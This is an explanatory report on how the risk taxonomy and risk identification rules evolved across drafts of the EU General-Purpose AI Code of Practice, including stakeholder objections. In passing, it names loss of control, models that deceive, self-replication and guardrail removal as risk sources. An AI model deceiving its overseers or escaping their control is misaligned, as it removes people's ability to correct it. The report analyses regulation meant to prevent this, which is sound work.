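# How the risk identification rules changed across the drafts of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025

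## What did the AI Act require, and how was the Code drafted?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary European Union document describing how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. EU law calls the companies that develop these models providers, and the Code calls those that sign it Signatories. One of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to the most advanced models and deals with systemic risk, which is roughly large-scale harm that comes from what those models can do.

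Before a Signatory can analyse or reduce systemic risks, it has to decide which ones its model poses. The Code calls this step risk identification, and the later steps cover only the risks identified here. Thirteen independent experts wrote three drafts and a final text between autumn 2024 and July 2025. They changed the rules for risk identification with each new version, especially the list of risks that every Signatory has to consider.

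### Which models carry the duty

Article 53 of the Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties. Under Article 51, a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators judge with technical tools such as benchmarks. It is also classed this way if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

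The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on numbers. The legal test is still capability, and the computing figure is a proxy for it. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) assumed that few models and few providers would fall into this group, and warned that the text might have to change significantly if that proved wrong.

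The most relevant duty for these providers is in Article 55(1)(b). As worded on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, it requires them to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. The rest of Article 55(1) covers model evaluation, serious incident reporting and cybersecurity. Article 55(1) does not list specific risks, so a provider relying only on Article 55 would have to work out what to look for from the definition of systemic risk.

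### The definition of systemic risk

That definition is one long sentence, point 65 on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. To count as systemic, a risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has a significant impact on the Union market.
- That impact comes from the models' reach, or from harm, whether "actual or reasonably foreseeable", to society in general or to fundamental rights, safety, public security or public health.
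- It can spread at scale across the value chain.

The hardest words to interpret are "specific to", because the definition does not settle which of two readings is right. On the narrow reading, they cover only risks that the most capable models create and weaker models do not. That would probably include expert-level help with building a biological weapon but not discriminatory output, since much smaller models produce it too. The broader reading also covers existing problems that high-impact capabilities make worse or more widespread.

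Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever a better model appears. A risk that only the leading models pose in one year may also come from ordinary models two years later. On the narrow reading, it would then stop being systemic, even though the danger would be no smaller. That seems like a reason to prefer the looser reading, but the literal text does not rule out such a result.

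The reference to the Union market also reads strangely next to harms such as loss of life. The Act is internal-market legislation, and the sentence presents damage to health or rights as a cause of an effect on the market. Because "or" separates reach from those damages, a model with an enormous number of users might meet this condition through its reach alone. The wording lists fundamental rights alongside public health and public security without ranking them.

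"Reasonably foreseeable" means that a provider cannot wait for harm to happen before it counts a risk. But someone who regards human loss of control over an AI system as speculation can argue that it is not reasonably foreseeable, and the definition sets no standard for how much evidence is needed.

The value chain runs from the model's provider, through downstream providers (the firms that build AI systems on the model), to the people who use those systems. A fault in the model can appear in every product built on the model. A harm confined to one company's use of the model would not meet this condition, however serious it was.

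### Did the Code have to name the risks?

Article 56 governs codes of practice. It assigns responsibility to the AI Office, which is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. They must aim to ensure that a code covers, among other issues, "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level", along with the sources of those risks where appropriate. Drafters could do this by listing the risks themselves or by setting a procedure for each provider to identify its own. The Code's drafters used both methods, in proportions that changed across the drafts.

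A second passage points towards a written classification. According to the European Commission's *Recital 116* page, codes "should help to establish a risk taxonomy" covering the type, nature and sources of systemic risks. A taxonomy has to be written down, but "help to establish" does not require a complete one. Recitals also carry less weight than articles, because they explain an EU law and guide its interpretation without creating duties of their own.

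The examples are in another recital. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page opens with broad categories: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Then come more particular concerns that "international approaches have so far identified" as needing attention:

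- intentional misuse, and unintended problems of control over a model that does not follow human intent
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to developing weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- the effects of tool use, such as control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination, with risks to individuals, communities or societies
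- disinformation and harm to privacy, with threats to democratic values and human rights
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a city, a field of activity or a community

This list counts against a narrow reading of "specific to", because it includes bias alongside nuclear weapons, and bias is not unique to the most capable models. But the list is weaker support for a broad reading than it may seem. The recital says only that international approaches have found a need to "pay attention" to these concerns, not that every provider must assess each one as a systemic risk. It also makes risk depend on circumstances such as a model's autonomy, its access to tools and how its provider releases it, which suggests judging each model separately. Companies and civil-society groups both quoted the Act in their favour.

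### What a provider gets by signing

Providers can show compliance with Article 55 by signing the Code or by other means. Article 55(2) allows them to rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the regulator initially assumes it complies, to the extent that the standard covers its duties. Article 55(2) provides no such presumption for following a code. The preambles of all three drafts are consistent with this. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, Signatories recognise that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act".

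In another clause of the same preambles, signatories accept that a gap in the Code does not free them from responsibility for systemic risks. A provider may therefore still have to assess a risk under the Act even if the drafters left it off a list. But the AI Office would have to make the case from the definition of systemic risk, because it would have no entry in the Code to cite.

Signing mostly helps a provider in its dealings with the regulator. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised Signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than companies that take another route. A provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In *EU Commission Publishes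 Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the law firm Paul, Weiss stressed that the Code creates no legally binding obligations and serves as guidance on existing ones.

The Commission and the AI Board found the finished Code adequate on 1 August 2025, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply the next day. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office could enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market.

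During the drafting, the Commission could also approve the Code by implementing act, a binding legal measure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, removed that option. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its assessment. The amendment did not change the definition of systemic risk or Articles 51 to 55, so the legal standard for the four texts is the same as when they were drafted.

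### Who wrote the Code, and when

The AI Office organised the process and appointed thirteen outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs (the Chairs) to write the Code. It chose them for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests, and also considered gender and geographic balance. The Chairs led four working groups. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, Working Group 2 covered risk identification, Working Group 3 covered technical measures against systemic risk, and Working Group 4 covered governance inside the companies. Matthias Samwald chaired Working Group 2, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired Working Group 3. The final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), lists the nine chairs and vice-chairs of Working Groups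 2, 3 and 4 as its authors.

The plenary had nearly 1,000 participants: model providers, downstream firms, industry associations, rightsholders, academics and civil-society organisations. It first met online on 30 September 2024. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes a repeated cycle in which the Chairs published a draft, the working groups discussed it in virtual meetings, and participants sent written comments through a survey. Representatives of the member states followed the work through the AI Board.

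Providers also had their own workshops with the Chairs, which the European Commission justified by saying that providers are the main addressees of the Code. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft was published. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the Chairs based that draft on the workshop and an open consultation. A speaker in the conference talk *The EU Code of Practice* later counted more than ten such workshops. Civil-society organisations had a workshop on 24 March 2025, for which the European consumer organisation BEUC thanked the organisers in *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice*. Unequal access to the drafters itself became a complaint.

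The submission counts below are those that the Chairs gave in the opening statements of the second and third drafts.

| Stage | Published | Written feedback due | Submissions | Place of the risk identification rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | before any draft | September 2024 | 427 | none yet |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 | Measures 6 and 8 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 | Commitments 3 and 7 |
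| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | no published count known | Commitment II.3 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | no further round | none | Commitment 2 and Appendix 1 of the safety chapter |

Drafting moved quickly, especially at the start. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. The Chairs then had three weeks, from 28 November to 19 December, to read 354 submissions and publish the second draft. In it, they cautioned that suggestions they had adopted might later be dropped, and that they might not yet have considered changes to passages that stayed the same. If the second draft did not reflect a comment, that is therefore only weak evidence that the Chairs had rejected it.

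Later rounds took longer. The Commission had announced the third draft for the week of 17 February 2025, but the Chairs postponed it to take account of feedback (Euronews, 2025), and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out on 11 March. *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by the digital-rights association COMMUNIA, notes that this was the last version on which the plenary could comment. More than three months passed between the close of the last survey and the final text, the longest interval in the process, and the Chairs did not send the changes they made in that time back to the plenary for written comment. They finished the code ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. If they had also missed 2 August, the Commission could have imposed common rules of its own.

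## Which risks did the first draft tell providers to identify?

The first draft of the Code covered risk identification in two measures, which together fill fewer than four of its 36 pages. Measure 6 set out a taxonomy that sorted systemic risks by type, nature and source, and Measure 8 explained how Signatories should use it to identify the risks of their own model. In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli called the taxonomy section brief and noted that Recital 110 of the Act already hinted at the taxonomy's elements. The Chairs described the whole draft as "light in detail".

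### Six risks that Signatories "will treat" as systemic

Under Measure 6 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Signatories "will treat" the following as systemic risks:

- cyber offence, such as finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in software
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, where a model helps someone to develop, design, acquire or use such weapons
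- loss of control, which the Chairs described only as issues related to the inability to control "powerful autonomous" models
- automated use of models for AI research and development, which could greatly speed up AI development and make its results unpredictable
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation, together with large-scale disinformation and misinformation, for example election interference, loss of trust in the media or the oversimplification of knowledge
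- large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies

Under the Act alone, a provider could read "specific to" narrowly and leave discrimination out, but a provider that signed a code with the words "will treat" would give up that argument for all six risks.

The entries are uneven. Loss of control gets one line and no example, while persuasion and manipulation covers everything from election interference to the milder concern that everyone will read the same simplified answers. Two of the entries depend on the phrase "large-scale", which the Chairs did not define by number of people or amount of damage.

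Automated AI research is an odd entry on the list because it names an activity, while the other five name harms or ways of causing them. Faster AI development isn't harmful by itself, but it might produce dangerous models before anyone has tested them or prepared for them. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, objected in its *EU AI Act* (2024) that this entry is at best a risk factor for other risks. The draft's definitions support the objection. Later in Measure 6, the Chairs defined sources of risk as elements that "alone or in combination give rise to risks", and automated research fits that definition better than it fits the list of types.

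Five of the Chairs' six risks have forerunners in an earlier list from the AI Office. In the summer of 2024, the AI Office asked the public whether this list of seven risks, based on Recital 110 and international approaches, was comprehensive. *Multi-stakeholder Consultation FUTURE-PROOF AI ACT* (2024), the form completed by the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis, contains the questionnaire. The sixth risk, automated AI research, was not listed separately, but the AI Office had mentioned models "training other models" as one aspect of loss of control.

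The Chairs also changed the risks they took over. The AI Office had put misinformation under malfunctions and disinformation under malicious use, and the Chairs merged the two into persuasion and manipulation. They took major accidents and harm to privacy, both named as risks in the questionnaire, off the main list and made them optional. They narrowed "harmful bias and discrimination" to large-scale, illegal discrimination.

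Whether unequal treatment is illegal usually depends on the ground for it and on the setting, such as hiring or housing, and the developer of a general-purpose model often does not know the setting in advance. A model that consistently describes one group in demeaning terms may do harm without breaking any discrimination law. Read literally, the word "illegal" meant that a Signatory did not have to treat such harm as a systemic risk.

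### Further risks that Signatories "may" identify

Signatories "may identify further systemic risks" beyond the six listed, such as major accidents or large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance. They may also identify any other way a model might do large-scale damage to health and safety, fundamental rights and democratic processes, security and critical infrastructure, the economy and the environment, human agency, or society in general.

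That sentence covers almost every serious harm, but Signatories did not have to act on it. A Signatory could have kept to the wording of Measure 6 without ever considering major accidents. However, the Act could still require more than a Signatory had promised.

Fundamental rights fared worst under this arrangement. Homo Digitalis had asked the AI Office to give them a separate category covering all rights, not just privacy and non-discrimination. The draft lists them as one item in the optional sentence. Non-discrimination is the only right with its own entry among the six, although the entry on persuasion mentions risks to human rights in general. The group had also wanted the Code to refer to infringements of rights, because a person can prove an infringement without proving harm. The Chairs wrote "privacy infringements" where the questionnaire had "harming privacy", but this one change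 is weak evidence that they were following the request.

### Nature and sources

The second part of the taxonomy covers the nature of systemic risks, meaning the attributes that affect how a provider might assess or reduce those risks. The Chairs listed eight dimensions with examples for each, and said the examples were not exhaustive and could overlap.

| Dimension | What it describes | Examples in the draft |
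|---|---|---|
| Origin | where the risk comes from | model capabilities; model distribution |
| Actors | who drives the risk | a state; an individual; an autonomous AI agent |
| Intent | whether anyone means to cause the harm | intentional; unintentional, including misalignment |
| Novelty | whether anything like it has happened before | precedented; unprecedented |
| Probability-severity ratio | how likelihood and damage combine | low-impact, high-probability; high-impact, low-probability |
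| Velocity | how fast the risk materialises | gradual; sudden; continuously changing |
| Visibility | whether people can see it happening | overt; covert |
| Course of events | how one event leads to the next | linear; feedback loops; chain reactions |

These dimensions could help a provider choose how to look for a risk, as two examples from Measure 6 show. A chemical attack by a small group would be intentional and sudden, with a low probability and a very high impact. A provider can test for this risk before release by checking whether the model gives useful help with the chemistry. The oversimplification of knowledge is unintentional and gradual, with no clear actor. Tests before release would reveal little about it, so a provider would have to watch how people use the model over months or years.

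The Chairs did not carry out this exercise for any of the six risks, and nothing in the draft required Signatories to do it. That explains why Hugging Face called the taxonomy "a list without further structure". The criticism is fair to the six types, which have no particular order or headings, but less fair to Measure 6 as a whole, which contained plenty of structure that the Chairs had not yet connected to the list. They may have meant to use that structure in later drafts. In their drafting principles, they mention that future rules might have to treat intentional and unintentional risks differently, and might be stricter for some ways of distributing a model than for others.

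The third part of the taxonomy lists sources of risk in three groups:

- Dangerous capabilities are things the model can do, such as carrying out cyberattacks, planning over long periods or replicating itself. The Chairs acknowledged that many of these abilities are also important for beneficial uses.
- Dangerous propensities are ways the model tends to behave. Examples are a tendency to deceive, bias, and confabulation, which means making things up.
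- Affordances and socio-technical context cover the model's surroundings, for instance its access to tools, the way the provider releases it and the number of people who use it.

Deception appears in the first group as an ability and in the second as a tendency. The repetition is useful because a model may be able to deceive its users but almost never do so. A provider that tests only for the ability will not learn how often the model deceives people, and one that observes only ordinary behaviour may miss what a malicious user could make the model do.

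The third group includes the balance between attackers and defenders and the vulnerability of society. No provider controls these factors, and they can change after release, so a model can become more dangerous even if it stays the same.

The AI Office's questionnaire had listed eight sources of risk, none of them a propensity. The Chairs kept six, including autonomy, access to tools and the potential to remove guardrails. They dropped the amount of computation and the training data set. Both are rough guides to how capable a model is, and the new list named the capabilities directly.

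### How Measure 8 used the taxonomy

Measure 8 committed Signatories to "continuously and thoroughly" identifying the systemic risks that may stem from their model, as part of the Safety and Security Framework that sets out their risk management policies. Under its only sub-measure, 8.1, Signatories "will determine and specify" the systemic risks that are "particularly relevant" to developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. To do this, they "will use" the risks listed in the taxonomy. They "may" also consider additional risks and refer to the taxonomy's other elements, nature and sources.

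So the six types were the only part of the taxonomy that a Signatory had to use at this step. According to a recital to Measure 6, providers can often identify risks best by considering how others could build the model into AI systems. A company that ran its own products, such as a chatbot, on its model had to take those products into account.

Measures 6 and 8 do not fit together perfectly. Suppose a provider has a very capable model that generates video. According to the AI Office's questions and answers, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), a model that works in a single medium may still count as general-purpose. Persuasion and manipulation is plainly a relevant risk for this model, but the provider concludes that CBRN risks are not relevant because the model gives no scientific advice. Measure 6 obliges the provider to treat CBRN risks as systemic, but does Measure 8 oblige it to assess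 them for this model?

The first draft could be read as requiring every provider to use all six listed risks, because it said the provider "will use" them and made no exceptions. It could also be read as letting the provider select from the six those that matter for its model. The second reading seems better, since the words "particularly relevant" would otherwise have no function. But another recital told Signatories to resolve doubts in favour of effective assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, which could support the stricter reading.

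The first draft's later measures start from the risks a Signatory has identified. Under Measure 9, the Signatory analyses the pathways from its model to each of those risks. It then maps the capabilities and propensities that open those pathways, and sorts them into tiers of severity. At least one tier must mark the point where the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. Measure 12 attaches safety and security mitigations to the tiers or to the warning signs behind them. If the video company left out CBRN risks at the start, it would have no pathways to analyse or tiers to set for them.

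Other clauses made such an omission harder to hide. The provider had to record its risk assessment results in a Safety and Security Report, with enough detail on method for someone else to judge the work, and send the report to the AI Office before placing a new model on the market. Sub-Measure 10.7 also called for "significant amounts of exploratory work", such as open-ended testing by qualified outsiders, to find risks that the provider had not yet identified. But no clause required the provider to explain why it had judged a listed risk irrelevant.

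### Was it a fixed taxonomy?

The first draft partly fixed the list of risks for providers to work through. It named six types, and Signatories had no say over whether those types counted as systemic.

Much of the surrounding text suggests that providers were not meant to work only from a fixed list. In a recital to Measure 6, Signatories recognise that the taxonomy is "non-exhaustive" and will change with scientific advances and changes in society. They could add risks of their own, and to meet Sub-Measure 8.1 they would have to judge which risks were particularly relevant to each model. The Chairs also wanted the code to keep up with the technology, and suggested in their drafting plan that providers might be expected to monitor changing sources such as incident databases and risk registers.

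The Chairs had not yet worked out how the risk taxonomy would be updated. The preamble provided for regular review by the AI Office, which "may encourage and facilitate" updates, but the Chairs acknowledged that the draft still lacked a section on reviewing and updating the Code. In its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024), the civil-society group ALLAI quoted the "non-exhaustive" recital and asked how the AI Office planned to keep the taxonomy current.

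A bigger gap was that the draft gave no criterion for including or excluding a risk. Measure 6 did not specify when a privacy infringement becomes large enough to be systemic, and Measure 8 did not define "particularly relevant". The closest thing to a test was a recital under which Signatories, when in doubt, interpret the taxonomy in light of the Act's definition of systemic risk and each risk's severity and probability. This helped clarify the entries but set no threshold. Two careful providers with very similar models could therefore have identified different sets of risks, and the AI Office would have struggled to show that either had broken the Code.

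The first draft gave providers a starting list of risks rather than a fixed taxonomy. It stated clearly that six things count as systemic risks, but it was vague about which of them a provider had to assess.

### What the Chairs asked respondents

The Chairs knew that the criteria were missing. In a box below the list of risks they put three open questions:

- What considerations or criteria are relevant when defining whether a risk is systemic?
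- On the basis of those criteria, which risks should the Chairs add to the main taxonomy first?
- How should the taxonomy address AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery?

The Chairs had already published six risks when they asked for criteria for choosing any others. A good criterion might have excluded one of the six, but none of their questions was about removing risks.

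The question about criteria also came close to the limits of what the Code could do. In the questions and answers that IEU Monitoring republished, the AI Office said the Code should not define key concepts from the Act. Its example was "general-purpose AI model", but the Act also defines "systemic risk". The Chairs could describe how to apply that definition to a particular risk, but they could not replace it, no matter how many respondents found it unclear.

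The European Commission's feedback form allowed 500 characters (around 80 words) for each of the three questions, compared with 2,000 for comments on individual transparency and copyright measures. Respondents could rate each part of the taxonomy (types, nature and sources) and Sub-Measure 8.1 separately, and could upload a document if they had more to say. Participants in that month's working group meetings could also answer the Chairs' questions in interactive polls, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

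The question about sexual imagery was the most specific of the three, and it is a hard case for the Act's definition. The harm to victims is severe, and generative models let people produce such images in large numbers. But image generators far smaller than the models covered by Article 55 can also make them, which would exclude this risk on the narrow reading. Recital 110 supports including it, since it names the spread of illegal content among its broad categories of systemic risk. The Chairs asked how the taxonomy should address the material, which suggests that they expected it to appear somewhere. The first draft mentioned it only in that question, not in the six risks or the examples in the optional sentence.

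## How did the second draft change the list and explain the choice of risks?

The European Commission promised on the first draft's feedback form to keep participants' answers confidential, so the public can read only the submissions that organisations published themselves. In those submissions, civil-society groups mostly wanted a longer list with more on fundamental rights, while a trade association and a professional society wanted to cut it back.

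### Objections to the first list

On 12 December 2024, a week before the second draft came out, Hugging Face argued that the Chairs had given too much room to "remote and speculative risks" and too little to harms with better evidence behind them. It called CBRN risks remote, and loss of control speculative and not clearly defined. It argued that manipulation depends so much on context that nobody can evaluate it by testing the model alone. It thought cyber offence and discrimination had more specific accounts of how harm would occur, but doubted that a developer could measure either risk without knowing where customers would use the model.

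Hugging Face's main worry was unintentional harm from careless commercial use on a very large scale. It cited the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a fault in one firm's security software caused computer outages around the world. Faulty code written by a model could do the same, and a welfare office that relied on a model to summarise people's files could wrongly refuse them benefits. Hugging Face proposed replacing the six categories with three: inappropriate use in critical settings, information security problems that come with scale, and abuse that models make possible on a much larger scale. It wanted independent researchers to lead the study of these risks, with developers supplying the information.

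Hugging Face also suggested that the list covered topics on which the largest developers had already published safety frameworks because those developers would presumably accept a code that followed them. This is a guess about motive, and Recital 110 and the AI Office's questionnaire explain most of the list at least as well. The objection about context also counts against some of Hugging Face's own proposals. Whether bad code shuts down a hospital depends on who installs it and what checks they run, and the model's developer knows even less about that than about the model's ability in chemistry.

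CDT Europe (2024), a digital-rights group in Brussels, made a similar argument about evidence and asked for more specific changes. It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the cyber and CBRN risks posed by existing technology. Researchers had thoroughly documented bias in existing models, yet the Chairs had put discrimination last. CDT Europe expected providers to work first on whatever the Code named, and thought they might read the order of the list as a ranking. It asked the Chairs either to put the least speculative risks first or to state that the order had no meaning.

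CDT Europe wanted the Chairs to delete "large-scale" and "illegal" from the discrimination entry. It argued that "large-scale" might lead providers to neglect discrimination against small minorities, and that "illegal" tied the entry to laws whose application to AI is still unclear. The group proposed covering bias in any decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It also asked for new entries on child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, invasions of privacy and mass surveillance.

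But it called for other entries to be narrower, to protect free expression. Every political campaign tries to persuade people, and what someone calls misinformation often depends on their politics. Research that leads to a vaccine can look much like research that leads to a biological weapon. If the Code described such risks too broadly, providers might block legitimate speech and science as a precaution.

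The argument from evidence is only partly convincing. CDT Europe and Hugging Face judged the evidence available in 2024, while the Chairs intended the Code for models that companies would release in 2025 and later. The Act also covers both actual and "reasonably foreseeable" effects. If the Chairs had waited for documented harm, they would have left out risks whose first documented case might be a catastrophe. But CDT Europe was right that providers have limited staff and money, and that work on speculative risks can take resources away from addressing existing harms.

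ALLAI accepted the six risks as important but asked for seven more:

- job losses and the decline of human skills
- dependence on a few similar models
- environmental impact
- large-scale unfair competition
- providers that become "too big to fail"
- loss of human agency and autonomy
- broad effects on fundamental rights

Several of these are hard to fit into the Act's definition because they come from the market as a whole, not from what one model can do. A provider can test its model for bias, but testing cannot show whether half the continent's hospitals depend on the same three models. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked for an explicit entry for "fundamental rights violations at scale", which is closer to the Act's wording.

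On the Commission's form, the trade association ACT | The App Association asked for a much tighter test, under which the taxonomy would cover only foreseeable risks "reasonably related to the intended use cases" of the AI. It applied the same test to sexual abuse material. Taken literally, the test would remove most of the list, since no company intends its model to be used for building weapons or attacking power grids. It also fits badly with Recital 110, which names intentional misuse, and with general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.

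The Europe Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, asked the Chairs to remove the entry on automated AI research in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024). The committee thought that faster research was good for European science. It also objected to listing "long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising" as a dangerous capability, because ordinary businesses use machine learning to forecast demand.

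### Ten considerations for choosing risks

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* replaced Measures 6 and 8 with Commitment 3, which contains the taxonomy, and Commitment 7, which sets out how Signatories identify the risks of their own models. In Section 3.1, which opens the taxonomy, the Chairs answered their November question about criteria by listing ten considerations they had used to choose the "selected systemic risks". Every Signatory had to include these risks and could use the same considerations to find others.

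In the draft, the Chairs did not apply the considerations to particular risks. The examples in this table illustrate what each consideration would favour or count against.

| Consideration | Would favour including | Would count against including |
|---|---|---|
| **Based on Article 3(65)** | | |
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | expert help with a biological weapon | fake images that small models can also make |
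| Significant impact | a long power cut across a region | an irritating but harmless error |
| Reach, or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | a flaw in a model with hundreds of millions of users | a loss of profit at one small firm |
| **Based on the nature of the risk** | | |
| High velocity | a cyberattack that outpaces the defenders | a gradual decline in workers' skills |
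| Compounding or cascading | a software failure that spreads from banks to shops | a mistake that affects one user and goes no further |
| Irreversibility | deaths from a released pathogen | a refused benefit that a court can restore with back pay |
| Asymmetric impact | a few people with a chemical weapon | harm that needs the combined actions of millions |
| **Practice-oriented** | | |
| Coverage in major international frameworks | a risk that the OECD and the United Nations both discuss | a risk that researchers have only just described |
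| Assessable by model providers | help with virology, which experts can test before release | job losses, which depend on employers and the economy |
| Established practice | biased output, which researchers already measure | a risk for which nobody has yet built a test |

The three considerations from Article 3(65) repeated the Act's words without interpreting them, so they did not settle what "specific to" means. The Chairs also mentioned "significant impact" without referring to the Union market, and omitted the definition's condition that the risk can spread at scale across the value chain. These omissions probably made little difference, because the Chairs told Signatories in a recital to consult the full definition when in doubt.

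The Chairs took two of the considerations about the nature of risks from the first draft's eight dimensions, but used them differently. In November, "gradual" and "sudden" only described how fast a risk develops. By December, high speed was a reason to put a risk on the list, and so was a chain reaction. The Chairs also added irreversibility and asymmetric impact, and dropped dimensions such as intent and visibility.

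This approach gives less weight to slow harms. If people gradually lose the ability to do their work without a model, the damage may be very hard to undo, but it isn't fast and no small group causes it. The Chairs had good reason to care about speed, since a fast-moving harm leaves little time to react. But people may not notice a slow harm until it is difficult to reverse.

For "coverage", the Chairs gave four examples of international documents: the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the interim version of the international scientific report on AI safety, an interim report by the United Nations' advisory body on AI, and an OECD paper on future AI risks. This consideration means providers don't have to assess a risk that concerns only one researcher, but it also delays the inclusion of new risks until international bodies have written about them. In a recital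 elsewhere in the draft, the Chairs had Signatories recognise the role of the precautionary principle, which holds that regulators need not wait for full scientific proof before acting on a possible danger. Signatories would also consider current trends in adoption and research when identifying risks. A provider that discovers an unfamiliar danger in its own model could cite this recital to support adding the danger to its assessment, but could not cite "coverage" or "established practice".

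The other two practical considerations partly address Hugging Face's point that developers cannot assess every risk by studying the model. The Chairs allowed for cases in which a provider can assess a risk but cannot reduce it. They counted both existing methods and those that someone could "reasonably" develop. But although the Chairs also counted work by scientists and others, "established practice" still favours the risks that large developers had already chosen to study, which was Hugging Face's complaint.

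None of the ten considerations concerns probability, although CDT Europe had asked for an explicit weighing of likelihood against severity. The closest is the phrase "actual or reasonably foreseeable", which sets a minimum but does not rank the risks. The first draft had a dimension for how probability and severity combine. The second draft still mentions probability in a recital on interpreting the taxonomy, so probability could affect how a Signatory reads an entry, but the Chairs did not list it among their reasons for choosing the five risks.

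The Chairs also did not explain how to combine the ten considerations, so a provider could apply them all honestly and still arrive at a different five risks. CBRN risks satisfy nearly all of them. Discrimination satisfies far fewer, because weaker models discriminate too, the harm need not be sudden, and courts can sometimes remedy it. Since discrimination was on the list, the Chairs cannot have required every consideration. But if a few were enough, it is hard to see why they did not select interference with critical infrastructure as a separate risk, since it can be sudden, spread between systems and do enormous damage. Perhaps they thought that cyber offence already covered most of it.

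All five selected risks also have counterparts among the first draft's six. The considerations may well have guided how the Chairs narrowed those entries, but they did not lead to any new subjects on the list.

### The five selected risks

The five selected risks were cyber offence, CBRN risks, large-scale harmful manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination and loss of human oversight. Since November, loss of control had moved from third place to last, and discrimination from last to fourth. The Chairs did not say whether the order meant anything.

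For cyber offence, the second draft moved the emphasis from a capability to its consequences. The first draft referred to offensive capabilities "such as vulnerability discovery or exploitation". The new entry covers capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical systems. A model that finds ordinary bugs in small programs no longer clearly fits the description. The CBRN entry gained a similar example, "significantly lowering the barriers of entry" for malicious actors, and a note protecting legitimate research. CDT Europe had raised the overlap between weapons research and medicine.

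#### Manipulation

"Persuasion and manipulation" became "large-scale, harmful manipulation". The Chairs removed disinformation, misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge. They kept election interference and added coordinated campaigns that harmfully distort public discourse, knowledge and behaviour.

They also required the manipulation to be "specific to high-impact capabilities of models such as autonomy, persuasion, and manipulation". None of the other four entries repeats this phrase from the Act. A provider could argue that using a model to write 10,000 crude false posts about a candidate falls outside the entry, because a much weaker model could do that. The argument would be weaker if the model ran the campaign itself, working out which voters were open to persuasion and adapting its messages to each one over several months.

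This change addressed part of CDT Europe's concern about ordinary political speech, because persuasion alone no longer counted as the listed risk. But the new wording did not cover very large numbers of cheaply made falsehoods, which can harm an election even if each one is unconvincing. A Signatory could still assess these as an additional risk to democratic processes.

#### Discrimination

The Chairs kept both words that CDT Europe had wanted them to delete and added further limits. The entry now covers risks from "model propensities", meaning tendencies in the model's own behaviour. It excludes intentional misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression, artistic freedom and scientific freedom.

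Three hypothetical employers use the same model to sort job applications. The first gives it neutral instructions, and the model ranks people with foreign-sounding names lower. If many employers use the model this way, the case falls within the entry. The second tells the model to reject people of a certain origin. This is also illegal, but it falls outside the entry because it is intentional misuse. The third gives the model its past hiring decisions, which were biased, and the model copies the pattern. This case is harder to classify because the bias began in the employer's data, but the model's tendency to imitate helped reproduce it.

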